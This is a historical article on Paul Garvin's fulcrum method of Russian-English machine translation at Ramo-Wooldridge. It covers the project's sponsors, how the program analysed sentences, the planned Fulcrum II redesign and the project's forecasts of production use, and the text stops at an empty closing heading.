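# Paul Garvin's Fulcrum machine translation at Ramo-Wooldridge and its forecasts of production use

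## What was the Ramo-Wooldridge translation project, and who paid for it?

The Ramo-Wooldridge translation project was an American research effort to translate Russian scientific text into English by computer. It ran from the late 1950s to 1967, first at Ramo-Wooldridge, an electronics and systems company in Los Angeles, and then at its successors, Thompson Ramo Wooldridge and Bunker-Ramo. The linguist Paul Garvin supplied the project's grammatical method, the "fulcrum" approach, in which the program searches for the word that gives the most information about the rest of a phrase or clause. The US Air Force and the National Science Foundation (NSF) were the main outside sponsors, and the company also contributed its own money.

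In machine translation, a computer program translates text from one human language to another. Researchers may run the program as an experiment and search its output for errors. In production translation, the program regularly translates documents for users. In either case, a person may correct the output before it reaches the reader, which is called post-editing.

Sponsors disagreed about whether post-edited text still counted as machine translation. The House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960) reports on four days of hearings, in which the Army's witness, Brigadier General William Ely, reserved the term for output that was 90 to 95 percent accurate without editing. Robert Samson of the Rome Air Development Center (RADC), the Air Force body that was a main sponsor of the Ramo-Wooldridge work, thought some post-editing would always be necessary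 but that readers would do it themselves. *Language and Machines* (1966), in which the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) judged the field for its government sponsors, also defined the term strictly, requiring useful text "without recourse to human translation or editing". By that standard, the Russian–English service of the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division (FTD) was not machine translation, because people post-edited the machine's output.

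### The demand for Russian translation

The case for publicly funding machine translation was based on the volume of foreign literature. Paul Borel of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told the House Committee on Science and Astronautics that Russian scientific output was about 780 million words a year. The United States was translating about 53 million of them, or 7 percent, and the government did or commissioned nearly all of that work. The CIA estimated that a human translator averaged no more than 2,600 words a day. A machine could translate between 3,000 and 50,000 words an hour, depending on the computer. The Air Force also complained that there was so much foreign literature that its use was delayed by five to eight months.

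The gap between 780 million and 53 million words overstates the need. John Bagnall, also of the CIA, testified that most of the 780 million words were in books, and that the books ordinarily repeated what Soviet periodicals had published several years before. A study that the Planning Research Corporation made for IBM, itself a builder of translation equipment, took a different measure. It counted only what US intelligence agencies required from Soviet publications, and arrived at 170 million words for 1960, of which translators were supplying 26 million. On that count, too, most of the demand went unmet, but the shortfall was a fifth of the size. (ALPAC later denied that there was a shortage at all.)

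The agencies also wanted different products. Since 1954 the CIA had been asking for something usable soon, even if it was far from perfect. The NSF's Burton Adkinson doubted that research scientists would have any use for the crude output then possible, and he had seen no convincing evidence that having people correct machine drafts was better than ordinary human translation. Nobody had an operational system in June 1960.

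### The 1954 demonstration and Garvin's work at Georgetown

Much of the early interest came from one afternoon's publicity. Leon Dostert, who directed the Institute of Languages and Linguistics at Georgetown University, left a 1952 conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) convinced that a small experiment would achieve more than further theory. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* describes how Dostert secured IBM's collaboration and chose Garvin, a Czech-born linguist on the Institute's staff, to do the linguistic work. Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program. Yngve (1997), who later led MIT's translation research, remembered a job interview at Georgetown before July 1953, when Garvin's system for translating some sample sentences was still a card file.

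On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an IBM 701 computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences in front of reporters. The operator knew no Russian. Most of the sentences were short statements from organic chemistry, such as "The quality of coal is determined by calory content". The program used six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting stems and endings separately.

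Garvin later explained in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954* how little the rules had to do. One of them, the "hyphen rule", split a word into stem and ending during dictionary lookup. The other five made the translation decisions, and each could examine only the item immediately to the left or right. If a rule found its cue there, it could either choose between two English equivalents or swap the order of two neighbouring items. Rule 1, for instance, put subject and verb into English order where the Russian verb came first. Where no rule existed to make the correct choice, Garvin entered in the dictionary the English word that suited the test sentences.

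The smooth output therefore did not show how well the system would translate a text its designers had not seen. Garvin acknowledged that the run on the computer "showed nothing about translation beyond what was already contained in the verbal rules". The experiment's way of stating the problem survived. It treated machine translation as a series of decisions about which word to select or how to arrange the words, with the program needing to recognise the cue for each decision.

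Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the experiment. The House report attributes the six rules to Dostert and only the coding scheme to Garvin. Christine Montgomery, in *The Fulcrum Approach to Machine Translation*, states that Garvin designed the experiment and IBM implemented his design. She worked with Garvin for years and is not a neutral source, but Garvin's rule-by-rule account makes her version more likely. Montgomery also called the experiment a demonstration of "possibility rather than feasibility". The newspapers did not make that distinction, and Dostert told them that in five years, perhaps three, electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact".

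In June 1956 Georgetown received a federal grant of $100,000 through the NSF, $65,000 of which came from the CIA. Dostert let groups with rival methods work side by side. Two of them aimed at complete translation, while Garvin's dealt mainly with analyzing Russian syntax, such as identifying the subject and object and which words belong together. All three methods were tested on a computer, and Georgetown then chose one of the other two, called "general analysis", for further development. Garvin's line of research continued in Los Angeles, and by June 1960 the House Committee on Science and Astronautics had reported that Thompson Ramo Wooldridge was pursuing it.

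### The company and its staff

Ramo-Wooldridge began working on machine translation before Garvin joined. In *Survey of the Field of Mechanical Translation of Languages*, a report for the Army dated May 1958, Reitwiesner and Weik (1958) record that the company reported on its machine translation work to the Air Force in June 1957, so the work must have begun some time before that. Garvin's affiliation on *Machine Translation* (Garvin 1957), a report to an international congress of linguists, suggests that he was still at Georgetown in August 1957. Reitwiesner and Weik name only Don Swanson among the company's researchers, and say that its linguistic support came from the University of California at Los Angeles. Garvin therefore moved between August 1957 and June 1960, quite possibly in the second half of that period.

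Before Garvin arrived, the company's work was largely simulation. Its researchers first simulated word-for-word translation and found the output redundant and badly ambiguous. They sorted the ambiguities into syntactic (a word's grammatical role is unclear), semantic (a word has several meanings) and idiomatic. They then gave each dictionary entry a set of grammatical codes and wrote rules for choosing a translation based on the codes of adjacent words. They were satisfied with a second, phrase-by-phrase simulation except in its semantics. According to Reitwiesner and Weik, Swanson hoped to have a program running on an IBM 704 computer in perhaps three to six months.

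A program was running by early 1960. Jules Mersel described it on the group's behalf in *Research in Machine Translation at Ramo-Wooldridge* (Mersel 1960), a paper for the National Symposium on Machine Translation, held in Los Angeles from 2 to 5 February 1960. Mersel said the system had moved from the IBM 704 to the larger 709, and called its syntax "heavily influenced by the work of Professor Paul L. Garvin". At the same meeting, Garvin explained the thinking behind the syntax and Swanson explained the research on multiple meaning. Montgomery, who had been with Garvin at Georgetown, worked in the company's Synthetic Intelligence Department.

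The old and new company names overlap in the records. Mersel spoke for "Ramo-Wooldridge Laboratories" in February 1960, and the House report has "Thompson Ramo Wooldridge" four months later, but a technical report to RADC still went out under the Ramo-Wooldridge name in February 1961. The change to Bunker-Ramo came between August 1963 and June 1964, the dates of two successive NSF contracts.

### Sponsors and contract sums

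In 1960 the work was funded partly by RADC and partly from the company's own research budget for 1959 and 1960, according to a note to Mersel's paper. The House Committee on Science and Astronautics lists two Air Force contracts with Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, for $38,000 and $92,000. These were small sums by the Air Force's standards. The contracts on the same list total about $3 million, and IBM held two of them, together worth $1,767,000, chiefly for a special-purpose machine that stored its dictionary on a glass disk. Since 1955 RADC had been planning a complete installation that would read Russian pages automatically and print them in English, and research on grammar was a minor part of that plan.

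The NSF began to pay in 1961. Its four awards, as ALPAC lists them, were these:

| Date | Contractor as named | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 1961 | Ramo-Wooldridge | $119,477 |
| 1 March 1963 (amendment) | Thompson Ramo-Wooldridge | $152,084 |
| 20 August 1963 | Thompson Ramo-Wooldridge | $50,223 |
| 30 June 1964 | Bunker-Ramo | $240,000 |
| Total | | $561,784 |

That is about 8.5 percent of the $6,585,227 that the Foundation spent on the field. Five universities received more. Ramo-Wooldridge was the only commercial company the Foundation funded. The Foundation's stated policy was to support only projects of scientific merit, so this is some evidence that it valued the work as research.

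The full cost of the project is harder to establish. The $130,000 in the House report covers only the early years, since RADC was still a customer in July 1965, when Bunker-Ramo delivered a final report on a syntactic analyzer. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research also paid for some of Garvin's writing. ALPAC reports that the Air Force spent $9,613,000 on machine translation research in the fiscal years 1956 to 1965, but does not divide the total by contractor.

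### The research cycle

Mersel wrote that the group's primary purpose was to develop techniques for systematic research on language, and he listed "a technique for practical automatic translation" among its further goals. That technique had to give the reader something more useful than no translation, or than one that arrived months too late, but it did not have to match a human translator who knew both languages and the subject.

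The team developed its translation rules in a cycle. Members who knew Russian and English studied a problem and proposed a rule, which programmers put into the computer and ran on text. The team then examined the errors, corrected the rule, and noted which problem now occurred most often, so they could work on it next. Nobody expected a rule to solve its problem on the first attempt. Mersel thought that running large amounts of text helped by testing old solutions and supplying examples, but that people still had to solve the problems.

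The post-editor at Ramo-Wooldridge collected data rather than polishing a document for a customer. For every Russian word, the program stored a record on magnetic tape with the possible English equivalents, the grammar code and the decisions it had made. The post-editor struck out only the equivalents that were plainly wrong in that passage, not those that were merely clumsy, and noted which other word in the sentence had determined the choice. Mersel explained this restriction with a hypothetical word that has two equivalents. An editor who chose by taste might pick the first 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. But the context might require the first in only 3 percent of cases and the second in 10 percent, so a rule based on the editor's taste would favour the wrong word.

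The team chose which problems to work on by how often they occurred. It considered a problem that appeared once in 100 words worth attacking however hard it was, but one that appeared once in 5,000 words worth attacking only if the solution was obvious and easy to apply. Mersel considered this the main difference between the group and academic linguists, who looked for complete solutions or for the most interesting problems. Garvin held a similar view to the end, calling the fulcrum approach "essentially an engineering solution" (Garvin 1967).

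One obstacle to production translation lay outside the translation cycle. Someone had to type the Russian text onto punched cards before the computer could read it. The group had cut the cost of typing from 3 cents a word at the beginning of 1959 to 1.1 cents, but a translating service paid a professional translator the same rate. Computer time, unlike typing, was quickly getting cheaper. The move from the 704 to the 709 made dictionary lookup eight times as fast for 40 percent more rent. Mersel hoped to replace the typing with automatic reading of print, which other groups in the company were working on.

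The frequency rule made good sense for a small team with a long list of faults, and it should have brought quick gains at the start. But it also left rare problems unfixed when they were difficult to repair, and together these could cause frequent errors. For example, fifty different problems that each occur once in 5,000 words will together produce an error every 100 words.

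## How did the fulcrum method translate a Russian sentence?

The program that the team corrected in this cycle, later known as Fulcrum I, looked up each Russian word in a machine dictionary, worked out how the words fitted together, and then improved the dictionary's rough English. Garvin's fulcrum method governed the grammatical analysis, the largest part of the program. Mersel (1963), in *Programming aspects of machine translation*, put the analysis at 10,000 computer instructions and the dictionary lookup at 6,000. Together, the two ran at about 45,000 words an hour.

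### Dictionary lookup and grammar codes

The computer's fast memory was too small for the whole dictionary, so the team kept it on magnetic tape in alphabetical order. The program read 4,000 words of text, sorted them alphabetically, compared them with one section of the dictionary at a time, and put the results back in their original order.

To save space, the team stored an average of only two and a half forms of each word, although most Russian nouns and verbs have many more. If the dictionary lacked a form, the program separated the ending from the stem, found an entry with the same stem, and used the ending to work out the form's grammar. Mersel reported one wrong result in a run of 10,000 words.

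By 1963 the grammar code in each entry had 108 binary digits. They recorded the word's class, the genders, numbers and cases it could have, and the cases it could require in a word that depended on it. The classes were based on a word's function in the sentence rather than the traditional parts of speech. Finite verbs, for instance, shared a class with adjectives that can act as predicates, while infinitives had their own class because they do not ordinarily take a subject.

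With binary digits, the computer could check whether two words agreed in a single instruction. The noun *raboty* ("work") can be genitive singular, nominative plural or accusative plural. The participle *vypolnennye* ("performed") can be nominative or accusative plural. In simplified form, the check compares the two codes and keeps a 1 only where both have one:

| | Genitive singular | Nominative plural | Accusative plural |
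|---|---|---|---|
| *raboty* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *vypolnennye* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the words belong together, *raboty* cannot be genitive here. A row of zeros would have meant the words did not belong together. The program checked government in the same way, for example by comparing the cases a preposition can govern with the cases a noun can have.

When a word had no dictionary entry under any form, the program guessed its grammar code from its ending and the four words around it. To test this routine, the team took a text of 9,641 words and treated each word in turn as missing. The guess was good enough for the grammatical analysis in 6,758 cases, or about 70 percent. That figure probably understates how well the routine guessed nouns and verbs, because the text was full of conjunctions and prepositions, which the routine was not designed to handle and a working dictionary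 would rarely lack. But the test hid only one word at a time, so the routine could normally use the codes of the neighbouring words, whereas in real text unfamiliar names often stand side by side.

The program also searched for idioms, but only those whose words were consecutive. Mersel kept the list short, partly because searching it took a lot of computer time and partly because almost any difficult phrase could be called an idiom. When the grammar codes of the separate words would have caused errors in the later analysis, the team gave the idiom its own code.

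### The fulcrum and the order of passes

Garvin (1960), in *Syntactic Retrieval*, identified the fulcrum, or most informative word, of each kind of grammatical unit. In a Russian clause, the fulcrum is the predicate, usually a verb. The predicate's number, and sometimes its gender, narrows down the possible subjects, and the cases it governs narrow down the possible objects. A subject is less informative because a singular noun may be one of several joined subjects, so its predicate can be singular or plural. The noun also doesn't narrow down the possible objects.

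In a noun phrase, the fulcrum is the noun, which determines the case and number of its adjectives. In a prepositional phrase, it is the preposition, which determines the case of the noun that follows.

The program could not go straight to the predicate, because it first had to establish which words could be predicates and which of them belonged to the main clause. It therefore made several passes through the sentence, each looking for one kind of structure. In February 1960 the order was:

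1. **Symbols and numerals.** The program gave each of these a grammar code based on the words around it.
2. **Words with several grammatical readings.** *Ponyatno*, for example, can mean "understandably" or "is understandable", and only the second can be a predicate.
3. **Inserted structures.** The program marked phrases such as "as it were" so that later searches could skip them.
4. **Modifier groups.** These consist of a participle or adjective and the words that depend on it, as in "analogous to this".
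5. **Relative-pronoun groups.** A relative clause has its own predicate, which the program might otherwise take for the main one.
6. **The main search.** The program found the predicate (or a gerund) and searched outward from it for the subject and objects, labelling prepositional phrases on the way.

The program could mistake a full stop in an equation for the end of the sentence. Montgomery recalled that such mistakes could make the text overflow into other parts of the computer's memory. At least once, the overflow overwrote the operating system at the service bureau where the team ran its program.

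By 1963 the team had added separate passes for noun phrases and prepositional phrases before the search for inserted structures. *Syntax in machine translation* (Garvin, 1963) also described two passes after the main search. One attached adverbs and other dependents to the predicate, and the other attached genitive phrases to the nouns before them.

The main alternative was predictive analysis, devised by Ida Rhodes of the National Bureau of Standards. Her program read a clause from left to right, checking at each word which earlier predictions it fulfilled and which new ones it raised. Garvin preferred passes because they dealt with grammatical problems in order of importance rather than order of appearance. Mersel thought the methods were more alike than they looked, since both connected a word with others that it predicted, and he noted that Rhodes's needed less storage. But predictive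 analysis left unfulfilled predictions for a later review, which Rhodes called "hindsight". This review had more to resolve in more complex sentences, and Garvin (1971), in *Operational Problems of Machine Translation*, objected that nobody had ever worked it out properly.

### A worked example

Garvin illustrated the passes in 1967 with an English sentence that he asked readers to imagine was Russian. It begins "These various compounds of copper have been treated" and ends "in the technical literature on many occasions".

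The earlier passes find three groups. One is "these various compounds of copper", whose fulcrum is the noun "compounds". Starting from that noun, the program finds the modifiers "these various" and the complement "of copper", which it has already identified as a unit. It labels the whole group a possible subject and the other two groups, the prepositional phrases "in the technical literature" and "on many occasions", possible complements.

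In a later pass, the program finds "have been treated", which is a single word in Russian, and labels it the possible predicate. In the same pass, it reads the predicate's grammar code to see which subjects and complements are likely, and fits the other groups around the predicate. "These various compounds of copper" becomes the subject, and the prepositional phrases become complements.

The program still has to choose an English noun, because the Russian word for "compound" can also mean "association". It searches the context, finds the complement "of copper", and selects "compound".

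Garvin called this illustration "grossly oversimplified", and the choice of noun is the part that generalises least, because somebody had to write a rule for that word and code the dictionary so that the rule would detect its cue. In 1963 Garvin had described choosing between meanings as much harder than syntax. The routines for it were piecemeal, with no organising principle comparable to the fulcrum. When no rule settled the choice, the program printed all the English equivalents, one below another.

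### From the analysis to English

Once it had analysed a clause, the program corrected the English in several steps. A "word combination" routine examined each verb together with its complements to choose a translation for the verb or for a preposition. The program then rearranged the words. For example, if it had found no subject before the predicate, it determined which of the words after the predicate should move in front of it. Next, it made choices that depended on a Russian word's case, number or gender, and inserted words that the Russian did not contain, including the definite article and prepositions such as "of", which Russian often expresses with a case ending. The record for each word had room for eight characters of inserted text before the word and six after it, enough for "of the" or "-ly".

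Mersel printed a sentence about General Powers and Senator Goldwater that went through this whole process. The dictionary lacked five of its words: both surnames and the Russian for "general", "senator" and "society". The translation began "General Pauzr Senator Goldvoter take (or occupy) the important position in the American obwvestve". It should have begun "General Powers and Senator Goldwater occupy an important position in American society". The "and" was missing because of an error in maintaining the dictionary.

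The missing-word routine had classed all five unknown words as nouns, so the analysis could continue. The second half of the sentence came out as "but we do not believe that they express the opinion of the majority", followed by "of the American people". Mersel calculated that without the grammatical analysis it would have read "but we not believe that they express opinion majority American people". The version with the analysis is clearly more readable, but Mersel chose the sentence. The program could not determine whether it had found the subject, and it left the word order unchanged, which was correct in this case.

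### Should the grammar be a separate table?

Garvin wrote the rules of Russian grammar into the program itself. He called this a bipartite system because it had two parts, a dictionary and an algorithm. Many other researchers favoured a tripartite system, with a dictionary, a general parsing algorithm and a separate table of grammar rules.

The main argument for a separate table was that a linguist could maintain it while a programmer maintained the algorithm. They had to agree only on the format of the rules, and the linguist could correct a rule without changing the algorithm. With a different table, the same algorithm could parse another language.

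Garvin called these arguments impressive but thought that the advantages disappeared once the table held a realistic grammar. In *Some Comments on Algorithm and Grammar in the Automatic Parsing*, Garvin (1966) argued that the function of a phrase often depends on words outside it, and that the distance the program must search varies from sentence to sentence. The most valuable improvements to a grammar would therefore let its rules take more context into account. But such improvements change the format of the rules, so the algorithm must change too.

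A large table also makes it harder to find the right rule. Somebody must either adapt the algorithm to the table, which makes the algorithm less general, or write another algorithm to guide the search. A linguist also can't easily tell which of many interacting rules caused an error. Garvin later put most weight on the order of the rules. He argued that a rule should run only after other rules have established the conditions for it, and he believed this was possible only if the rules were part of the algorithm. This is an overstatement, since a table can also specify the order in which its rules apply.

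Garvin's own design was also hard to maintain. The output of each pass was the input to the next, so a correction to an early search could upset the later ones, and every correction to a rule meant changing the program. Linguists and programmers had to work closely together. By 1971 Garvin considered staffing the most complex practical problem in the field, and he did not believe one person could be good enough at both linguistics and programming.

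The design was also difficult to reuse for other languages, because the searches followed the structure of Russian and a new source language needed a new analysis. Garvin accepted this limitation. He thought researchers should find out whether satisfactory machine translation was possible at all before looking for the most economical way to cover many languages. He did propose building the program from self-contained subroutines, which would make it easier to alter. Josselson (1971) recorded that Wayne State University adopted Garvin's word classes, with modifications, for its own Russian–English system.

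In *The Place of Heuristics in the Fulcrum Approach to Machine Translation*, Garvin (1968) conceded that separate tables suited small experimental systems, particularly in linguistic research, but maintained that their advantages were less clear in a system meant to translate arbitrary text. His argument is plausible, though he did not compare the two designs on the same text.

### What Fulcrum II changed

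Fulcrum I mixed the analysis of Russian with the production of English. It replaced the Russian words with English equivalents during dictionary lookup, and most later steps refined this word-for-word draft. Fulcrum II, the redesigned version, was to analyse the whole Russian sentence before producing any English. Montgomery wrote that its dictionary entries contained more detailed grammatical and semantic information to help the program determine which words depended on which. Where Russian and English differed too much for word-by-word replacement, the program was to generate the English from scratch.

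*The Fulcrum Syntactic Analyzer for Russian*, a 1967 conference paper by Garvin, describes the new order of passes. As in 1960, the program began with symbols and words that had several grammatical readings, but it could now choose some of the readings provisionally. It then marked the clause boundaries that were certain. Three processing cycles followed, one each for inserted structures, dependent clauses and independent clauses.

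In 1960, relative clauses and main clauses needed separate passes. In Fulcrum II, the cycles shared one main subroutine, which assembled noun groups, then predicate groups, and then clauses. The noun stage had ten steps and the predicate stage had fifteen, most of them running from right to left. For each predicate, the program attached the objects and complements before it looked for the subject. A final subroutine joined the clauses into a sentence.

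The other major change was that Fulcrum II could revise its decisions. *The Fulcrum Approach*, Garvin's 1980 retrospective, gives the example of a noun whose ending may be either genitive or accusative. If the noun follows another noun, the genitive is usually correct, as in "the form of the diagram". The program therefore labels it genitive and sets a "flag" to record that the decision is provisional. If a later pass finds a verb that is missing a required object, the program looks for a flag and checks whether the flagged noun could be that object. If so, it relabels the noun accusative.

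The same procedure could recover a missing subject. In the Russian for "In the experiment the goals will be fulfilled", the word for "goals" comes directly after "experiment" and can also mean "of the goal". The program first reads the two words as "the experiment of the goal". It then finds that the plural predicate "will be fulfilled" has no subject, so it changes "of the goal" to "the goals".

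Garvin decided against having the program carry both readings forward until it had enough information to choose, because one reading was more likely than the other and could be kept in most sentences. He judged which reading was usual from his knowledge of Russian grammar rather than by counting examples.

This method catches only mistakes that leave a required part of the sentence missing. If a verb can do without an object, a noun wrongly labelled genitive goes undetected. The dictionary must also record which verbs require an object, and in 1971 Josselson still listed this among the facts about Russian that nobody had codified. In 1967 Garvin expected Fulcrum II to take another four to six years, but the team never fully implemented it, so there are no translations from which to judge its design.

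### The limit of one sentence

Both versions worked on one sentence at a time. Garvin illustrated the difficulty with a Russian sentence made up of the words for "motor buses", "replaced" and "trolleybuses", in that order. Either noun could be the subject, because each has the same form in the nominative and the accusative. The program took the noun before the predicate as the subject, which is usually right, and produced "Motor buses have replaced trolleybuses". But if the previous sentence is "We no longer have motor buses", the sentence must mean that trolleybuses have replaced motor buses.

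Some sentences with the object first were easier. In the Russian for "Of great interest is the question", the words rule out the usual reading, so a richer dictionary could handle such cases. The sentence about the buses required what Garvin called "a form of 'understanding'" of the content of particular sentences. He considered using stored information from earlier in the text to resolve such ambiguities, but he developed this idea less than the rest of Fulcrum II.

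## What was forecast about production translation, and by whom?

In April 1967, the year the work ended, Garvin wrote that Fulcrum II, a program meant for production, could be running in four to six years, given money and staff. This is the project's only known forecast that gave a timeframe for a production program. Earlier statements were vaguer or concerned something narrower than a translation service.

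| Date | Speaker | Quality | Timing | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1958 | Swanson | None stated | An experimental program in perhaps three to six months | None stated |
| February 1960 | Mersel | More useful than no translation, or than one that came months late | "Much sooner" than high-quality translation | None stated |
| February 1960 | Mersel | Does not apply: dictionary lookup only | 32 times as fast over two years | A move to the IBM 7090 computer |
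| April 1967 | Garvin | "Acceptable", with no measure | Fulcrum II running in four to six years | Funding and staff |

### The company's confidence in 1958

Swanson hoped to have a working experimental program within months. When Reitwiesner and Weik surveyed the field for the Army, no group expected to translate a freely chosen text, even in a single science, for at least six to twelve months. Several hoped to produce crude translations in that time, and others thought a working program was years away. Reitwiesner and Weik concluded that nobody could judge the worth of machine translation for at least a year.

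The company seems to have been more confident about its grammar. According to Reitwiesner and Weik, its rules for resolving syntactic ambiguity were "believed practically complete", though open to refinement. This belief was premature. It rested on simulated translation, and by February 1960 the group was using a syntax routine that owed much to Garvin. A study of equipment had concluded that existing machines would be adequate for translation, although specially designed ones would probably do it more cheaply.

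### Mersel's lower target

In February 1960, Mersel said he believed that the group could get useful results "much sooner" if it aimed only to improve on having no translation or a late one. He did not object to aiming higher. He didn't specify a year, a volume of text or a customer.

Mersel's argument was partly about human translators. He accepted that experts had produced many excellent translations, but was "seriously skeptical" that they could keep up the standard as readers asked for more material and wanted it sooner. He was therefore comparing the machine with what translators could deliver in time, a lower standard than their best work. This comparison favours the machine only if readers are waiting for translations, and ALPAC later denied that they were.

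Mersel reported that typing a Russian text onto cards still cost as much as having someone translate it, even after the savings of 1959, which came partly from having people check the typing by eye. At 1.1 cents a word, typing the 170 million words that the Planning Research Corporation estimated intelligence agencies needed in 1960 would have cost $1.87 million, more than the Air Force's entire machine translation research budget of $1.4 million that year.

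Mersel considered typing uneconomic, so production translation had to wait for a machine that could read print. Baird-Atomic was building one for the Air Force, and told the House Committee on Science and Astronautics that the machine was designed to read about 1,000 characters a second. However, somebody first had to photograph the text onto film. Most of the committee's witnesses expected print readers to be ready by the time the translation programs were.

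The outlook for dictionary lookup was better. On top of the eightfold gain from the IBM 709, Mersel expected another factor of four from the IBM 7090, which had faster tapes and memory. Together these made a 32-fold gain in two years for twice the computer cost, or one-sixteenth of the original cost per word. Mersel concluded that the cost of lookup would no longer be an argument against machine translation.

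This forecast was about computers, and it was reasonable because most of the gain had already been achieved. But Mersel considered dictionary lookup easy apart from its cost, and faster lookup did not help the program choose the right meaning of a word.

### The date of 1961

In June 1960 the House Committee on Science and Astronautics reported that most witnesses found it very difficult to predict when an operational system would arrive, and that the only optimistic estimate was some time in 1961. That estimate probably came from the Air Force, which expected to demonstrate a print reader, IBM's glass-disk dictionary and an automatic printer working together by the autumn of that year.

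That date should not be attributed to the Ramo-Wooldridge project, because the committee did not have time to call every contractor and did not list Thompson Ramo Wooldridge among the organisations that testified. Adkinson of the NSF told the committee that some groups were aiming at "a crude and yet useful product in the most immediate future". This fits what Mersel had said about three months earlier, but Adkinson did not name the groups.

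The agencies were already discussing how to run a production service. Borel of the CIA wanted a central facility, though not an exclusive one, because a machine could translate far more than any one agency needed. General Ely preferred general-purpose computers in many places. The committee agreed that it was not too soon to plan, but noted that some people would doubt the value of any output not close to 100 percent accurate.

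### The National Science Foundation surveys

The project may also have described its plans in a government survey series, the National Science Foundation's *Current research and development in scientific documentation* (1957). The series began in July 1957 and collected descriptions of work in progress twice a year, with one part on mechanical translation. Reitwiesner and Weik listed Ramo-Wooldridge among the eleven "contributing organizations" for that part of the first issue, which suggests that the company supplied its own entry, although the Foundation's staff may have edited it. Henderson and Ripple (1960), for example, compiled the sixth issue, which appeared three months after Mersel's talk.

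The wording of the project's survey entries is unverified for every issue from the first to no. 14 (1966), so the surveys provide no evidence on whether the project forecast near-term production translation for government users.

### Did the lower target escape Bar-Hillel's objection?

Some researchers thought that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who became the first full-time paid researcher in machine translation at MIT in 1951, wrote that it "is not a reasonable goal, not even for scientific texts", a passage Richard See (1964) quoted in *Science*. He argued that human translators often need knowledge of the world as well as of the two languages, and sometimes a great deal of it. The Machine Translation Archive's *Index of Organizations and Affiliations* dates his "demonstration of the non-feasibility" of such translation to 1959, so the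 argument was already in circulation when Mersel spoke.

Edward Cannon of the National Bureau of Standards made a similar point to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics. A careful translator consults grammars, scientific texts and special glossaries, and Cannon thought storing all of that information in a machine would be too expensive for many decades. He concluded that researchers had to aim for less and choose what to store.

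Mersel had already lowered his target for quality. Bar-Hillel objected to combining full automation with high quality, and Mersel wanted the automation without insisting on the quality, so the objection as stated did not apply to him. The lower target also left some of the work to the reader. A chemist reading about chemistry could often pick the right word from the equivalents the program printed, using the kind of knowledge the program lacked.

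A program without such knowledge also makes mistakes that the reader cannot see. In Garvin's example of the motor buses and trolleybuses, the program chose the subject without offering an alternative and produced a fluent English sentence that could mean the opposite of the Russian. Readers tend to assume that smooth English is correct, and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard warned the House Committee about this danger.

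Yngve added that accuracy percentages meant little, because some errors matter much more than others. He told the committee that a 95 percent accurate translation might get the familiar material right and lose the 5 percent that was important and new. This was a serious problem for Mersel's target, because people who wanted Soviet research quickly wanted it for what was new in it. Lowering the target made it achievable in principle, but did not show that readers could rely on the translations.

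### Garvin's advice against a service

Gilbert King, who had invented the Air Force's glass-disk dictionary, told ALPAC that his company, Itek, planned to sell a "machine translation" service in which people would correct the output. According to the National Academies edition of the committee's report, Garvin and J.C.R. Licklider of IBM both said they would not advise their companies to set up such a service. Garvin probably said this between April 1964, when ALPAC first met, and August 1965, when its chairman submitted the report.

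The committee did not record Garvin's reasons in that passage, but cost was probably one of them. Just before the passage, the committee described post-edited machine translation that had taken slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. A company paying for typing, computer time and a post-editor would have found it hard to charge less than a translator.

When Garvin advised Bunker-Ramo against selling post-edited output, he was judging a business the company could have started at the time, not predicting that the fulcrum method would fail. The company was also working for the Air Force on adapting advanced fulcrum techniques to a production system, and completed its final report on that work on 1 November 1966. Garvin evidently saw no conflict between this work and his advice.

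### The forecast of April 1967

In the computing magazine *Datamation*, Garvin described Fulcrum II as "ultimately intended to be the basis for a new production machine translation system", which would replace the inadequate ones then in use. The team had essentially completed the plans and the major flowcharts, though not all the details. He forecast that, with the necessary funding, the program could be finished and running "within four to six years", or between 1971 and 1973. The exact time would depend on the level of effort and on finding staff, who were scarce.

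The 1973 date applied only to the program, and Garvin did not write that government users would be receiving translations by then. The production system was a further aim, which would presumably still have required someone to build a large dictionary, find a cheap way of entering Russian text and organise a service. Garvin claimed that a working experimental program, Fulcrum I, and a design for its successor existed in April 1967.

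Garvin was also vague about quality. He wrote of "acceptable" translation and expected the new program to recognise even some of the most involved Russian sentences, but he gave no error rate and did not say whether people would have to edit the output. He did not name a sum of money either, so the condition about funding is hard to test unless the funding stopped altogether.

Garvin presented the forecast as a middle way between two approaches that he thought had failed. The "brute-force" approach, as he called it, relied on very large dictionaries, or on a large dictionary and an equally large table of conventional grammar rules. It had produced translations on a fairly large scale, but he considered it "fundamentally unimprovable" because each extension of the tables created at least as many errors as it removed. The "perfectionists" wanted a complete theory of both languages before they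 began, and so put off translation indefinitely. Garvin thought ALPAC had judged the field's achievements by the brute-force systems and its future by the perfectionists' standards.

Garvin overstated his disagreement with ALPAC. He quoted the committee as finding that no machine translation without human editing was "in immediate prospect", but then said it saw no prospect "in the foreseeable future". His forecast could have come true without contradicting the sentence he quoted, because a program four to six years away was not an immediate prospect.

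### Did Garvin make extravagant claims?

In 1980, Garvin said he "never made extravagant claims in the beginning of machine translation research". The known record supports this. Dostert, not Garvin, told reporters in 1954 that electronic translation might be an accomplished fact within five years, and the belief that the company's grammar rules were nearly complete probably predates Garvin's arrival. Mersel, speaking for the group in 1960, was cautious about quality and gave no date for useful translation.

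Garvin's 1967 forecast came after the early years he was defending, but it was not extravagant either. He attached conditions to it and allowed several years for the work. In the same article he distanced himself from old news stories claiming that "fundamental breakthroughs" had made workable translation imminent.

Garvin's confidence in the method is easier to criticise. In 1967 he presented the fulcrum approach as the way to acceptable translation, although the version he was relying on had not yet been programmed. In 1980 he still maintained that the question was how best to do machine translation, not whether it was possible. His positive evidence was that researchers in artificial intelligence and psycholinguistics had since arrived at similar ideas, which he admitted was "quite inconclusive".

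## How good was the output, and what happened after the ALPAC report?

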